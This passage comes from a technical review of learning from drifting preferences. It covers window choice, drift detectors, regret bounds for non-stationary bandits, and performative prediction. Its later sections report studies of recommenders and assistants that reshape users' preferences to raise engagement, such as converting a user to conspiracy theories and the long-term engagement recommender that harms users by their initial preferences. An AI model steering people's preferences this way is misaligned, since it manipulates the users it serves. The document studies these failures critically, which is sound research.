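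A developer has to know the budget in advance to use the formula. In experiments on language models, Son and colleagues either set $\gamma = 0.95$ or calculate it from the true date of the change, which a developer with real data would not know.

### Choosing the window from the data

Bong and colleagues choose their bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation. They remove each comparison in turn, predict it from the others, and keep the bandwidth that predicts best overall. This is likely to select too wide a bandwidth for estimating a current preference. Most removed comparisons have both earlier and later neighbours, so the errors from preference change partly cancel, but an estimate of today's preference can use only past comparisons. An analyst can avoid this problem by predicting each comparison only from earlier ones.

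Prediction error is also a weak guide to whether smoothing helps. Bong and colleagues simulated 50 options over 50 dates, with one comparison of each pair per date. Fitting each date separately put options an average of 3.75 places from their true rank, and smoothing reduced this to 2.29. Yet the leave-one-out error in predicting winners was 0.37 for both methods. When the simulated probabilities did not follow a Bradley-Terry model, smoothing reduced the average rank error from 10.70 to 5.48, but the prediction error was 0.49 for both methods. The true ranks are unknown in real data, so an analyst relying on prediction error would have seen no reason to smooth.

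Choosing between windows this way can take a lot of data. Suppose one window gives a gap of 0, which is correct, and another gives 0.2, so they predict choice probabilities of 50% and 55%. The first window's log-likelihood is higher by an average of about 0.005 per choice, but this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it takes about 1,600 choices for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. A program with many users could choose one discount factor for all of them, if their preferences drift at similar speeds.

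Another approach is to keep all the data until a test detects a change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that compare a model's performance in two windows and report drift when the difference passes a threshold. Some adjust the window size automatically, keeping observations until drift occurs. A detector with a fixed window can miss rapid changes if the window is large, or gradual changes if it is small. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), ADWIN and PUDD adapt their windows, but users must set the size for the vast majority of detectors.

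*The Window Dilemma* also points out that detectors without labels can find changes only in the inputs. For preference data, such a detector would show that people had started asking different questions, but not that they had started answering the same questions differently.

Tests for a change in preference detect it later than would be best for the estimate. Suppose a user has picked the brief answer 73% of the time over 300 choices and then becomes indifferent. Dropping the old choices gives a better estimate of the new probability after about five new choices, but the expected difference between the two periods reaches three standard errors only after about 47 new choices. A threshold of one standard error would detect the change much sooner, but it would also raise a false alarm in about a third of tests on a user whose preferences were stable.

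A program can also compare many window lengths at once. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) uses windows that are each twice as long as the one before, for problems in which rewards fluctuate with an unknown period. The aim is to find the shortest window that ranks the average rewards correctly, which has to be long enough for the fluctuations to cancel. If a weekly fluctuation has amplitude 2 and the average rewards differ by 0.5, the window must cover more than two weeks.

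The method learns the window length without knowing the period, but it needs an initial calibration and gives slightly wider confidence intervals. The extra width depends only on the logarithm of the number of windows, so the ladder can cover a large range of lengths with little widening. Ten windows, for example, cover lengths that differ by a factor of 512. The method targets the average reward, so it does not handle a permanent change in preferences, for which the window should be short enough to exclude old choices.

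A program can keep several models, each trained on a different window of data, instead of choosing one window. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested training windows of 100 to 2,000 observations for detecting unusual data. After a change, the model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest but ended up more accurate. The paper's method therefore combines models whose windows vary between 1,000 and 3,000 observations. The same trade-off arises when a program fits rewards, though the test did not involve preferences.

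### When pooling wins

Under a steady trend, pooling all the data is best when the best window is at least as long as the record. By the formula for $w^*$, this happens when the total change is less than about 1.4 times the standard error of the pooled estimate. This threshold shrinks as the number of choices grows. For a user who is close to indifferent, the standard error is 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000, so pooling is better if her gap has changed by less than 0.28 in the first case and 0.028 in the second.

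Pooling can be unsafe even when no drift is detected. An estimated trend reaches twice its standard error only when the total change is about 6.9 times the standard error of the pooled estimate. At that size, pooling already has three times the mean squared error of the best window.

After a sudden switch, pooling all the data beats dropping the old data if the switch is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two periods' estimates. With 990 old choices, 10 new ones and a user near indifference, that standard error is 0.64, so the program should keep the old choices unless it expects a larger switch. With 100 new choices instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.21. Giving the old choices less weight can do better than either keeping them at full weight or dropping them, but the best weight depends on the size of the switch, which is unknown.

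Pooling also makes sense when preferences fluctuate around a stable average and the goal is to estimate that average. If preferences follow a known cycle, the program should weight choices by their place in the cycle. For a user who wants brief answers on working days and long ones at weekends, last Saturday's choice is a better guide to this Saturday than Friday's choice is.

One person's preferences may also need different windows. If a user's taste for brevity changes quickly while her taste for warmth stays constant, no single discount factor suits both. Discounting old choices fast enough to track her taste for brevity throws away useful data on warmth, while pooling all her choices gives an outdated weight on brevity.

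## The cost of acting on an out-of-date reward

An error in an estimated reward harms the user only when it changes what a program does. Suppose a program estimates that a user values brief answers over long ones by 2, and it keeps using that estimate after her preferences change. If the true difference falls to 0.5, she still gets the answers she prefers. If it falls to −0.5, every brief answer she gets is worse for her than a long one would have been.

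### Regret against a fixed and a moving benchmark

Regret is the reward a program loses compared with some benchmark. Write $\mu_t^k$ for the expected reward of option $k$ at time $t$, and $a_t$ for the option the program picks. Static regret compares the program with the best single option for the whole period, and dynamic regret compares it with the best option at each moment:

$$\text{static} = \max_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^k - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{a_t}, \qquad \text{dynamic} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\mu_t^k - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{a_t}$$

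*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an extreme example with two options. People always prefer A during the first half of the period and B during the second. A program that offers A throughout has almost no static regret, because no single option would have done better. But it offers the wrong option half the time, so its dynamic regret grows in proportion to $T$.

A pooled fit can fail in the same way, because it follows a permanent switch only once the new choices outnumber the old ones. If a user's gap moves from +2 to −2 after 300 choices, she gets about 300 wrong answers and loses 2 on each, or 600 in total. A program that used only her latest 100 choices would give about 50 wrong answers, for a total loss of 100. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that policies designed for stable rewards fail to track changes in the best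 option.

### From estimation error to lost reward

The link between error and regret follows from first principles. Suppose every estimated reward $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $r$. The program picks the option $\hat k$ with the highest estimate, while the best option is $k^*$. Then

$$r(k^*) \le \hat r(k^*)+\varepsilon \le \hat r(\hat k)+\varepsilon \le r(\hat k)+2\varepsilon$$

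so the program loses at most twice its largest error. The worst case arises when it underestimates the best option by $\varepsilon$ and overestimates another by the same amount. Adding a constant to all the estimates doesn't change the program's choice, so we can pick the constant that makes $\varepsilon$ smallest. With two options, $2\varepsilon$ is then simply the error in the reward gap.

Now suppose the program knows the reward exactly, but $\ell$ steps late. Let $v_s$ be the largest change in any option's reward between steps $s$ and $s+1$. The error at time $t$ is at most the sum of the last $\ell$ of these changes. When we add up the errors over the whole period, each $v_s$ appears at most $\ell$ times, and all the $v_s$ together stay within the variation budget $V$. Therefore

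$$\text{dynamic regret} \le 2\ell V$$

With a delay of 100 steps and a budget of 10, the program loses at most 2,000, however long the period is. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) uses a similar bound. If we divide the period into batches of $\Delta$ steps and take the best fixed action in each batch, the loss over the whole period is at most of order $\Delta V$ compared with taking the best action at each step.

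A real program also has to deal with noise. If it averages the latest $w$ observations of each option, drift adds an error no larger than the total change over those $w$ steps, and sampling adds an error of order $1/\sqrt w$. Leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

$$wV + \frac{T}{\sqrt w}$$

The sampling and drift terms are equal when the window length is $w = (T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $T=10{,}000$ and $V=10$, the window is 100 steps long and each term is 1,000, so the regret is of order 1,000, or 0.1 per step. A window of 400 steps would halve the sampling term but quadruple the drift term.

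This window grows with $T$ at the same rate as the best window for estimating a steady trend. It can be much too short for other kinds of drift, because the bound has to cover the case where all the changes point the same way. For example, the changes in a random walk with steps of 0.01 add up to a budget of 100 over 10,000 steps, so the formula gives a window of about 22 ratings. The best window for estimating that walk, given in the previous section, was 173 ratings.

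### A reward frozen before a lasting change

If a developer trains a reward model once and never updates it, the delay $\ell$ grows by one at every step. Suppose the user's gap moves from +2 to −2 after training and stays there. The program then loses 2 with every answer, or 20,000 over 10,000 answers. More training data from before the change would only make the estimate of the old preference more precise. Son and colleagues' guarantee doesn't limit these losses, because it covers only the reward at the end of training. With regular updates and a fixed budget of 10, the bound on the average loss per step falls from 0.1 over 10,000 steps to 0.01 over 10 million.

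How often a developer should retrain depends on the speed of drift. Suppose each retraining recovers the current reward exactly, and no option's reward changes by more than $v$ per step. The loss $i$ steps after retraining is at most $2vi$, which adds up to about $vn^2$ over $n$ steps. If retraining costs as much as losing $C$ units of reward, the total cost per step is at most about

$$vn + \frac{C}{n}$$

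This is smallest when $n=\sqrt{C/v}$. With $v=0.001$ and $C=10$, the developer should retrain every 100 steps. If preferences drift four times as fast, she should retrain twice as often.

### The lower bound

Besbes and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee a better rate. In their setting, called a multi-armed bandit, the program sees only the reward of the option it picks. For any program, some sequence of rewards within the budget causes regret of at least order

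$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

The proof divides the period into batches and picks the best option in each batch at random. One hard case has 100 batches of 100 steps. In each batch, one of two options succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and a coin toss decides which is better. The rewards change by at most 0.1 at each of the 99 boundaries between batches, so the total change is at most 9.9, which is within a budget of 10.

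If the program tries each option 50 times in a batch, the observed difference in success rates has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the true difference. It can't reliably find the better option before the batch ends, and what it learns doesn't help in the next one. Guessing would lose an average of 0.05 reward per step, or 500 in total, and no program can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the difference between the options were larger, the program would find the better one sooner, and if it were smaller, the program would lose less reward with each mistake.

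Besbes and colleagues match the lower bound, up to a factor logarithmic in $K$, by restarting a standard algorithm called Exp3 at regular intervals. Exp3 gives each option a weight. It usually picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, and sometimes picks one uniformly at random. An option's weight rises when it yields a reward, and rises more if the algorithm rarely picks that option. Each restart makes all the weights equal again.

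In simulations with two options and a fixed budget of 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew as $3\sqrt T$, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$. If the budget grows linearly with $T$, as it does for an endless random walk, worst-case regret must also grow linearly.

Regret can grow more slowly if rewards change only a few times. With at most $L$ changes in $T$ steps, regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$ is possible, or about 320 for ten changes in 10,000 steps. For rewards that drift smoothly, *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) reports that Jia and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds in 2023, but their methods require knowing how smooth the rewards are.

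### Rewards that depend on features

A program that scores answers by their features can use the rewards observed for one answer to predict the reward of another. In a generalised linear bandit, the average reward of an answer with features $x$ is $\mu(x^\top\theta_t)$, where $\mu$ is a known curve such as the logistic function and $\theta_t$ holds the person's current weights. The budget $V$ now limits the total change in these weights.

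Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, list regret bounds of order $\Gamma^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by Russac and colleagues (2020, 2021) for weights that change $\Gamma$ times and are constant in between. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* argues that the number of changes can greatly overstate the drift. If a user tires of jokes a little every day, their weights change 365 times a year, and a method tuned to that number would discard old choices too quickly.

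If the budget $V$ is known instead, that paper proves a rate of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when each option has only one non-zero feature, and $V^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ in general. It also describes a method that works when the budget is unknown, with little or no increase in regret. For linear rewards, *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* gives a corrected bound of $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, replacing the $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ that earlier papers had claimed. Periodic restarts are enough to achieve the corrected bound.

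The table compares these rates for 10,000 steps, with either a budget of 10 or a total of ten changes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of options or features, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

| What changes | Regret | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\sqrt T$ | 100 |
| Rewards, at most $L$ times | $\sqrt{LT}$ | 320 |
| Rewards, within a budget | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 |
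| Weights of a linear reward | $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 1,800 |
| Weights of a logistic reward (2021) | $V^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ | 2,500 |

Lee and Oh also reach $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for logistic rewards. Earlier methods repeatedly refit the weights to stored choices. Lee and Oh's method updates the current weights using only the newest observation, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the number of past observations. It keeps a discounted summary of how much information the older observations gave about each feature.

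The constants in these bounds can matter as much as the rates. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a large change in the reward hardly changes people's choices. If reward gaps can reach 5, the curve's smallest slope is about 1/150. The 2021 bound is proportional to the inverse of this slope, about 150, while Lee and Oh's bound is proportional to the square root of that inverse, about 12.

### Pairwise feedback

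In a dueling bandit, the program offers two options at each step and sees which one the person prefers. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) defines the regret at each step as the best option's average chance of beating the two offered options, minus one half. If the best option leads both by a gap of 2, the regret for that step is 0.38.

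They prove regret of order $\sqrt{SKT}$ when preferences change $S$ times and $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the variation budget is $V$, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds match, so learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards doesn't worsen the rate. But the algorithm needs $S$ or $V$ as an input. Without $S$, the first bound rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is about three times as large for ten changes. When they measure regret by the Borda count, their bound grows as $T^{5/6}$.

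The algorithm runs two copies of Exp3, each of which proposes one option and gets a reward if its option wins. It also adds a little weight to every option at each step, so that an option that has fallen out of favour can recover. In long simulation runs with abrupt random changes, this did only slightly better than the version without the extra weight. Adaptation therefore helped less in that test than the worst-case guarantee suggests.

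Counting every change can make a problem look harder than it is. In an example by Kleine Buening and Saha, the user prefers A to B and A to C with probability 55% at every step, while her preference between B and C reverses each time. Both $S$ and $V$ are about as large as $T$, although A is always the right choice. They count only changes in which option beats all the others, and get regret that grows as the square root of the product of this count and $T$. Their algorithm doesn't require this count in advance. It drops options that have clearly lost over some past interval and brings them back at random times to check whether they have improved.

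Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, go further and don't count even a change of winner as significant if some option remains safe, meaning that its regret stays small over every interval. They show that tracking only the significant shifts is sometimes impossible. Suppose a coin toss before each question decides whether a user ranks three styles A, B, C or C, B, A. She is almost indifferent between neighbours in her ranking but always picks her first choice over her last. Offering B every time would cause almost no regret. But over many tosses every pair splits evenly, so a program can't learn from the comparisons which style is safe. Any program has regret of at least $T/8$ in some case of this kind.

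If the Bradley-Terry model holds at every moment, this example cannot occur. For any three choices ranked first, second and third, Suk and Agarwal require the first to beat the third by at least as much as the first beats the second or the second beats the third, but by no more than those two margins combined. The logistic curve meets both conditions because it rises with the reward gap and flattens out as the gap grows. Under these conditions, their algorithm achieves a regret rate of $\sqrt{K\tilde L T}$ for $\tilde L$ significant shifts, and also achieves the budget rate, without knowing the number of shifts or the budget.

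### Sequential decisions and unknown drift

In a sequential task, a wrong action can also lead to a worse state, and the consequences of an action may change along with the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) addresses this problem with optimism, which means acting as if uncertain quantities had favourable values.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give a general way to turn an algorithm for stable problems into one for changing problems. It runs copies of the algorithm over intervals of different lengths and restarts when they reveal a change. In most of their settings, which include bandits and sequential tasks, regret is of order

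$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $V$ measure all changes in the environment. The algorithm needs to know neither. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, extends the approach to continuous optimisation. For generalised linear bandits, however, Lee and Oh point out that Wei and Luo's guarantee requires a fixed set of options. A chatbot faces a new set of possible answers with every prompt.

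Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that low noise in feedback makes estimation easier but doesn't remove the loss from checking options that may have improved unobserved. Suppose a user dislikes jokes, so each one loses 1 unit of reward, but she may come to like them enough that leaving one out loses 1 unit. Over $T$ steps, a program that tries a joke every $m$ steps loses about $T/m$ on these tests and up to $m$ by noticing the change late. For 10,000 steps, testing every 100 steps minimizes the bound on the total loss, which is then about 200. A program that never tested would not detect the change, even with noise-free feedback.

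If the user's taste stays the same, the tests are wasted. Zhang proves that even without noise, no single algorithm can match the algorithms designed for each known budget. In the worst case, the single algorithm's regret is larger by a factor of at least order $(T/K)^{1/4}$, which is about 8 for two options and 10,000 steps. For linear bandits, the thesis *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) proves the first lower bound that depends on the noise level. Its algorithms improve on earlier ones when total noise is low, but their regret doesn't yet match that bound.

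### What dynamic regret leaves out

Dynamic regret adds up losses from different dates, so it needs a common scale. Comparisons don't set a scale for rewards, and win probabilities depend on how consistently the person answers. Suppose a user gets tired and her β falls from 1 to 0.5. If she is given the worse of two answers with a reward gap of 2, the loss in win probability is 0.23 instead of 0.38, though she may want the better answer just as much.

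Dynamic regret also scores every action by the preferences held at that moment. When Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse such requests, obeying her earlier instruction counts as a loss. Someone who thinks the earlier instruction should count would need a different benchmark, and a program with low dynamic regret might score badly on it.

The guarantees also assume that the program doesn't influence how preferences change. Lee and Oh assume that noise in the rewards doesn't affect how the weights change, and describe this as standard in the field. A program's actions depend on the noisy rewards it has seen, so the assumption excludes preferences that react to those actions. If preferences do react, the benchmark uses the ones that actually arose and ignores those that other actions would have produced. For example, an assistant could give only brief answers until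 the user could no longer stand long ones, after which its dynamic regret would stop growing.

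## Preferences shaped by the system that learns them

When an assistant's answers change what its user likes, each estimate affects the data for the next one. The pseudo-true parameter then depends on earlier estimates, so we have to ask where the whole sequence ends up.

### Stable and optimal estimates

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually handle changing data by repeatedly refitting the model to new data and deploying it. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data that results from its deployment leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower prediction error when each is measured on the data that results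 from its own deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a version with invented numbers, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the true probability is $0.6+0.25\,\theta$. The stable value of $\theta$ is 0.133, where the prediction and the true probability are both 63.3%. Squared error is lowest when $\theta$ is 0.2, where the model predicts 70% but the true probability is 65%. The error is lower there because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. Similarly, the model of a user with the lowest squared error may be one that makes her more predictable.

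Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Both standards measure only prediction error, not whether the user is better off.

Refitting converges to a stable model if the data don't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues call a system $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most $\varepsilon$. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They also assume that the loss curves upwards by at least $m$ everywhere, and that its slope changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameters or the data. One refit then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon L/m$.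 If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}$$

every refit brings the models closer together, and they converge to a single stable point.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that there is no guarantee if any of these assumptions fails. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who alter some of their data to look more creditworthy. Refitting settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly to the model but did not settle when they reacted strongly. The applicants' original data were real, but their reactions followed an assumed formula.

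### A preference that follows the estimate

Here is a derivation for a single reward gap, with invented numbers. Without the assistant, the user's gap between brief and long answers would be $g$. The higher the assistant's estimate, the more brief answers it gives, and the user comes to like what she gets. In each round, her true gap is $g$ plus $a$ times the last fitted gap. With unlimited data in each round, a fit to that round's choices recovers the gap exactly, so

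$$d_{t+1} = g + a\,d_t, \qquad d^* = \frac{g}{1-a}$$

where $d^*$ is the stable point. Each refit multiplies the distance from it by $a$. At $a=0.5$ the fits approach twice the original gap, and at $a=0.9$ ten times. At $a=1$ every round adds another $g$, so the estimate grows without limit, and above 1 it grows faster and faster.

If the program fits the gap to ratings by squared error, the general condition for convergence is exactly $|a|<1$. For a Bradley-Terry fit with gaps kept between −2 and 2, the condition guarantees convergence only up to an $a$ of about 0.42, because the logistic loss is nearly flat at large gaps. The fits in this example converge for $a$ up to 1, so the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

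Now suppose the program pools the data from all rounds, and treat its estimate as the average of all the gaps so far. After $n$ rounds, the next round changes the estimate by

$$d_{n+1} - d_n = \frac{g-(1-a)\,d_n}{n+1}$$

This is zero at the same stable point, $g/(1-a)$. But the step size shrinks as the record grows, so the remaining error falls only in proportion to $n^{-(1-a)}$. The table shows both methods for $g=1$ and $a=0.5$, starting with a round in which the user has no assistant.

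| Rounds | Newest data only | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.96 |

The program comes within 0.01 of the stable point after 8 rounds if it uses fresh data each round, and after about 12,700 rounds if it pools the data. With weekly refits, that is about two months with fresh data and more than 240 years with pooling. A real Bradley-Terry fit averages probabilities instead of gaps, but it has the same stable point and approaches it at the same rate once it is close.

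Pooling does better when people react against what they get, for instance out of boredom. At $a=-1.5$, fits to fresh data swing ever more widely (1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63), while the pooled estimates (1, 0.25, 0.375) approach the stable point of 0.4. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, that refitting to a mixture of past rounds leaves the stable points unchanged. They also prove that averaging the last two rounds guarantees convergence for reactions up to about 15% stronger, by their measure, than refitting to only the newest data does.

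At the stable point, the model predicts that the user will choose brief answers 88% of the time, and she does, so testing it on new choices would reveal no error. But without the assistant she would choose them 73% of the time. Measured in log-odds, the estimated preference is twice the one she would have had.

If feedback differs between options, it can also change their ranking. Suppose that, without the assistant, a user would value a brief style at 1 above a baseline and a humorous style at 0.8. If $a$ is 0.2 for the brief style and 0.6 for the humorous one, their stable values are 1.25 and 2, so the humorous style ranks first.

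An estimate that starts out wrong can become correct. Suppose a user's original gap is 0.2 in favour of brief answers, and her reward for whichever kind the assistant gives her rises by 1. The assistant gives brief answers when its estimate is positive and long ones when it is negative. The gap then has two stable points, 1.2 and −0.8. If the first estimate comes from 25 choices, there is about a 31% chance that it has the wrong sign. In that case the assistant gives long answers, the user comes to prefer them, and later data confirm the estimate.

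### Separating the user's part from the system's

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives the same recursion for least-squares fits with any number of features and shows that two refits are enough to recover $a$ and $g$. In the example, the first three fits are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The second change is half the first, so $a=0.5$, and $g = 1.5 - 0.5\times 1 = 1$. This works before the fits have converged, and also if they never converge.

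The calculation needs precise fits. With 1,000 choices per round, the estimate of $a$ in this example has a standard error of about 0.24. The calculation also requires $g$ to be constant. A user whose own preference grew from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 without influence from the assistant would produce the same three fits. Hardt notes that when the model-independent part varies over time, the ratio of successive changes no longer measures the feedback. A more direct approach is to withhold personalised answers from some randomly chosen users and estimate $g$ from their choices, provided that the other users don't influence them.

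Hardt also shows that penalising large estimates can stop them from growing without limit. If a least-squares fit adds $\delta$ times the squared estimate to its loss, the estimates approach $g/(1+\delta-a)$ whenever $|a|<1+\delta$. With $g=1$, $a=1.5$ and $\delta=1$, they approach 2. The user's current gap is then $1+1.5\times 2 = 4$, so the estimate is half that gap and twice the gap she would have had without the system. If feedback is equally strong for all options, the penalised fit still ranks the options as the original preferences would.

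Preferences can also respond slowly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let people's response also depend on their current state and give conditions under which refitting still converges. Suppose the user's gap moves only a tenth of the way towards $g+a\,d_t$ in each round. At $a=0.5$, the fits approach the same stable point, but the error shrinks by 5% per round instead of 50%.

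*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the model's influence with outside drift, and defines stable and optimal points that move over time. In the scalar example, if $g$ rises by $v$ per round, the stable point rises by $v/(1-a)$ per round and the fits lag behind it by $v/(1-a)^2$. With $a = 0.5$, the stable point moves twice as fast as it would without feedback, and the lag is four times as large.

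### Simulated users who change with what they see

The scalar example assumes its feedback. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from biased assimilation, the idea that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent the user's preferences and each item as vectors $p$ and $q$ of length 1, and her rating of an item is $p^\top q$. Seeing the item changes her preferences to

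$$p + \eta\,(p^\top q)\,q$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ controls how impressionable she is. Each viewing divides the tangent of the angle between $p$ and $q$ by $1+\eta$. If she starts at 60 degrees from an item and $\eta = 0.1$, her rating is 0.5 at first and 0.97 after 20 viewings. If she had disliked the item, she would have come to dislike it more.

A recommender can therefore pick any item the user likes slightly and show it forever. Its total regret against the highest possible rating stays below a constant, however long it runs. When many users share a few items, their preferences collapse towards the nearest items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

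As an alternative goal, Dean and Morgenstern propose keeping a user's preferences where they started. Showing only the item closest to her initial preference fails, because even a small mismatch pulls her towards that item. A random mixture of items can work, such as two items at equal angles on either side of her initial preference. If users become less impressionable over time and the available items are varied enough, regret measured against the initial preference grows only logarithmically. The recommender has to know that initial preference, and Dean and Morgenstern give conditions for inferring it from ratings collected while recommendations were already changing the user's preferences.

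*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three other psychological effects: mere exposure (people come to like what is familiar), operant conditioning (rewards strengthen a behaviour) and hedonic adaptation (people get used to pleasures). In the paper's simulations, the effects produced distinct behaviour. A designer who assumes the wrong effect could even get the sign of $a$ wrong.

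Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, learn the dynamics from data instead. They train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to predict each user's next preferences. They assume a choice model that turns these preferences into choice probabilities, so the network can learn from observed choices alone. To test a new recommender before deployment, they run it on a simulated user. After each recommendation, they sample the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

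They trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and validated it on another 2,500. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that the recommendations they expected would satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more consistent, which gave recommenders an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. One kind of recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The penalised versions also had to score well by the user's initial preferences and by her "natural" preferences, which she would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the average total engagement value of the chosen items, judged by each set of preferences.

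| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement by current preferences but did worse than nothing by the other two measures. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised version was trained on the added measures, so it is unsurprising that it does well by them.

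These results used the true user dynamics for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network for both, the network still ranked the penalised recommender first. But it greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one, giving it a total score of 7.17 across the three measures when the true total was 3.36. The researchers also designed the environment to reward manipulation, so the experiment can't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people.

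### Eight objectives for a changing person

Measuring an induced shift doesn't determine whether the system should avoid it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues studied that question with the decision process mentioned in the first section, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each possible cognitive state $\theta$ of the person has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition probabilities cover this state as well as the state of the world:

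$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same event can then have a different value under each $\theta$. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In one example, a system has the option of showing Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob reports at each moment, converting him is worthwhile from the third step. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. In a third, clickbait pleases a user now but lowers her trust in later recommendations.

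Carroll and colleagues use these examples to compare eight objectives. Here, "natural" preferences are the ones the person would have if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, yet makes Derek a poet |
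| Natural-shifts reward | Natural ones | Gives up on improving them, and can still change actual preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it may change the person |
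| ParetoUD | All that the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

Current methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time resembles initial reward. Regular refitting doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies and the system keeps him that way, he will say he wants more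 of them in each new survey. This is a stable point in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems where preferences can change only once and irreversibly, a sufficiently long horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward whenever it raises the long-run average reward.

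The examples are deliberately simple and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The researchers also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better estimation would not remove the failures.

### Whose preferences should count

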